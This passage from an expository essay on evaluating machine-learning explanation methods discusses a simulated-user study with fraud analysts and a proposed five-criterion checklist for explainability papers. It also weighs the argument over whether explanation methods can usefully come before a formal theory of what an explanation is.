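A test on a real task gave weaker support. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated users with professional analysts who had reviewed online purchases for fraud in an earlier study. It measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. None of the three explanation methods had helped the analysts do better than they did with the model's score alone, and the simulated users showed no significant improvement either.

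This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Martin and colleagues trained each simulated user on only 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two tests that are too small to detect a difference will usually both find none. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' decisions on individual purchases only about as well as the fraud model's score did, so they revealed little about how the analysts thought.

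### Whether methods may come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues' own proposal is a checklist with five criteria for papers on explainability. For a paper that offered a solution to the hospital's problem, the questions might be:

- Definition: does the paper state exactly what it means for a model to rely on the label, and who needs to know?
- Falsifiable claims: could an experiment prove the paper wrong? For instance, it might claim to detect every model whose average score moves by more than five points without the label.
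- Faithfulness: does the paper test the explanations against what happens when the label is gone, instead of showing a few convincing heatmaps?
- Application: what would a hospital do with the answer? It might cover the labels, retrain the model or refuse to buy it.
- Evaluation in context: do radiologists who use the method reject the right models more often than radiologists who don't?

If a user study is impossible, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept a formal score instead, but only if earlier experiments had shown that the score predicts how well people do the task. This condition is demanding, since such scores predicted usefulness poorly in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment with fraud analysts.

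The checklist would make it harder for a paper to succeed with a vague promise to increase trust. Reviewers would still have to judge whether five points is the right limit and whether the radiologists' task was realistic. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite papers that meet each criterion separately, but acknowledge that perhaps no paper meets them all. They don't test whether papers that meet more of the criteria lead to more useful explanations. They also ask reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a careful evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which would address the incentives more directly than the checklist alone.

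Some researchers would object that it can be reasonable to develop methods before theory. In deep learning, engineers developed successful designs long before anyone could explain why they worked, and explanation methods might develop the same way. New methods can also help practitioners now, while a theory may take years. And if many of today's methods are badly flawed, building a theory around them could waste effort.

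Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate. Research on explanations has no such sign of progress, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion. They use "foundations" to mean clear goals and ways of evaluating methods, not theorems about existing methods. They aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods, nor are they criticizing research that studies the inside of models mainly for scientific understanding.

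The comparison with deep learning is a good argument for better tests, but a weaker one for starting with formal definitions. Deep learning researchers did not need to agree on what it means to recognise a cat, because they could count how many labelled pictures a model got right. SHAP started from formal axioms, but Chen and colleagues' participants were still no better with it at judging whether a score would rise. Experiments like theirs can measure progress on a particular task even if researchers never agree on what an explanation is.

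Methods without a finished theory may also be useful in the hospital's case. Once someone suspects that the label affects the scores, the hospital can remove it and compare the scores, without any explanation method. Noticing the problem in the first place is harder, and a heatmap that nobody has formally justified might draw a radiologist's attention to the corner of the image.
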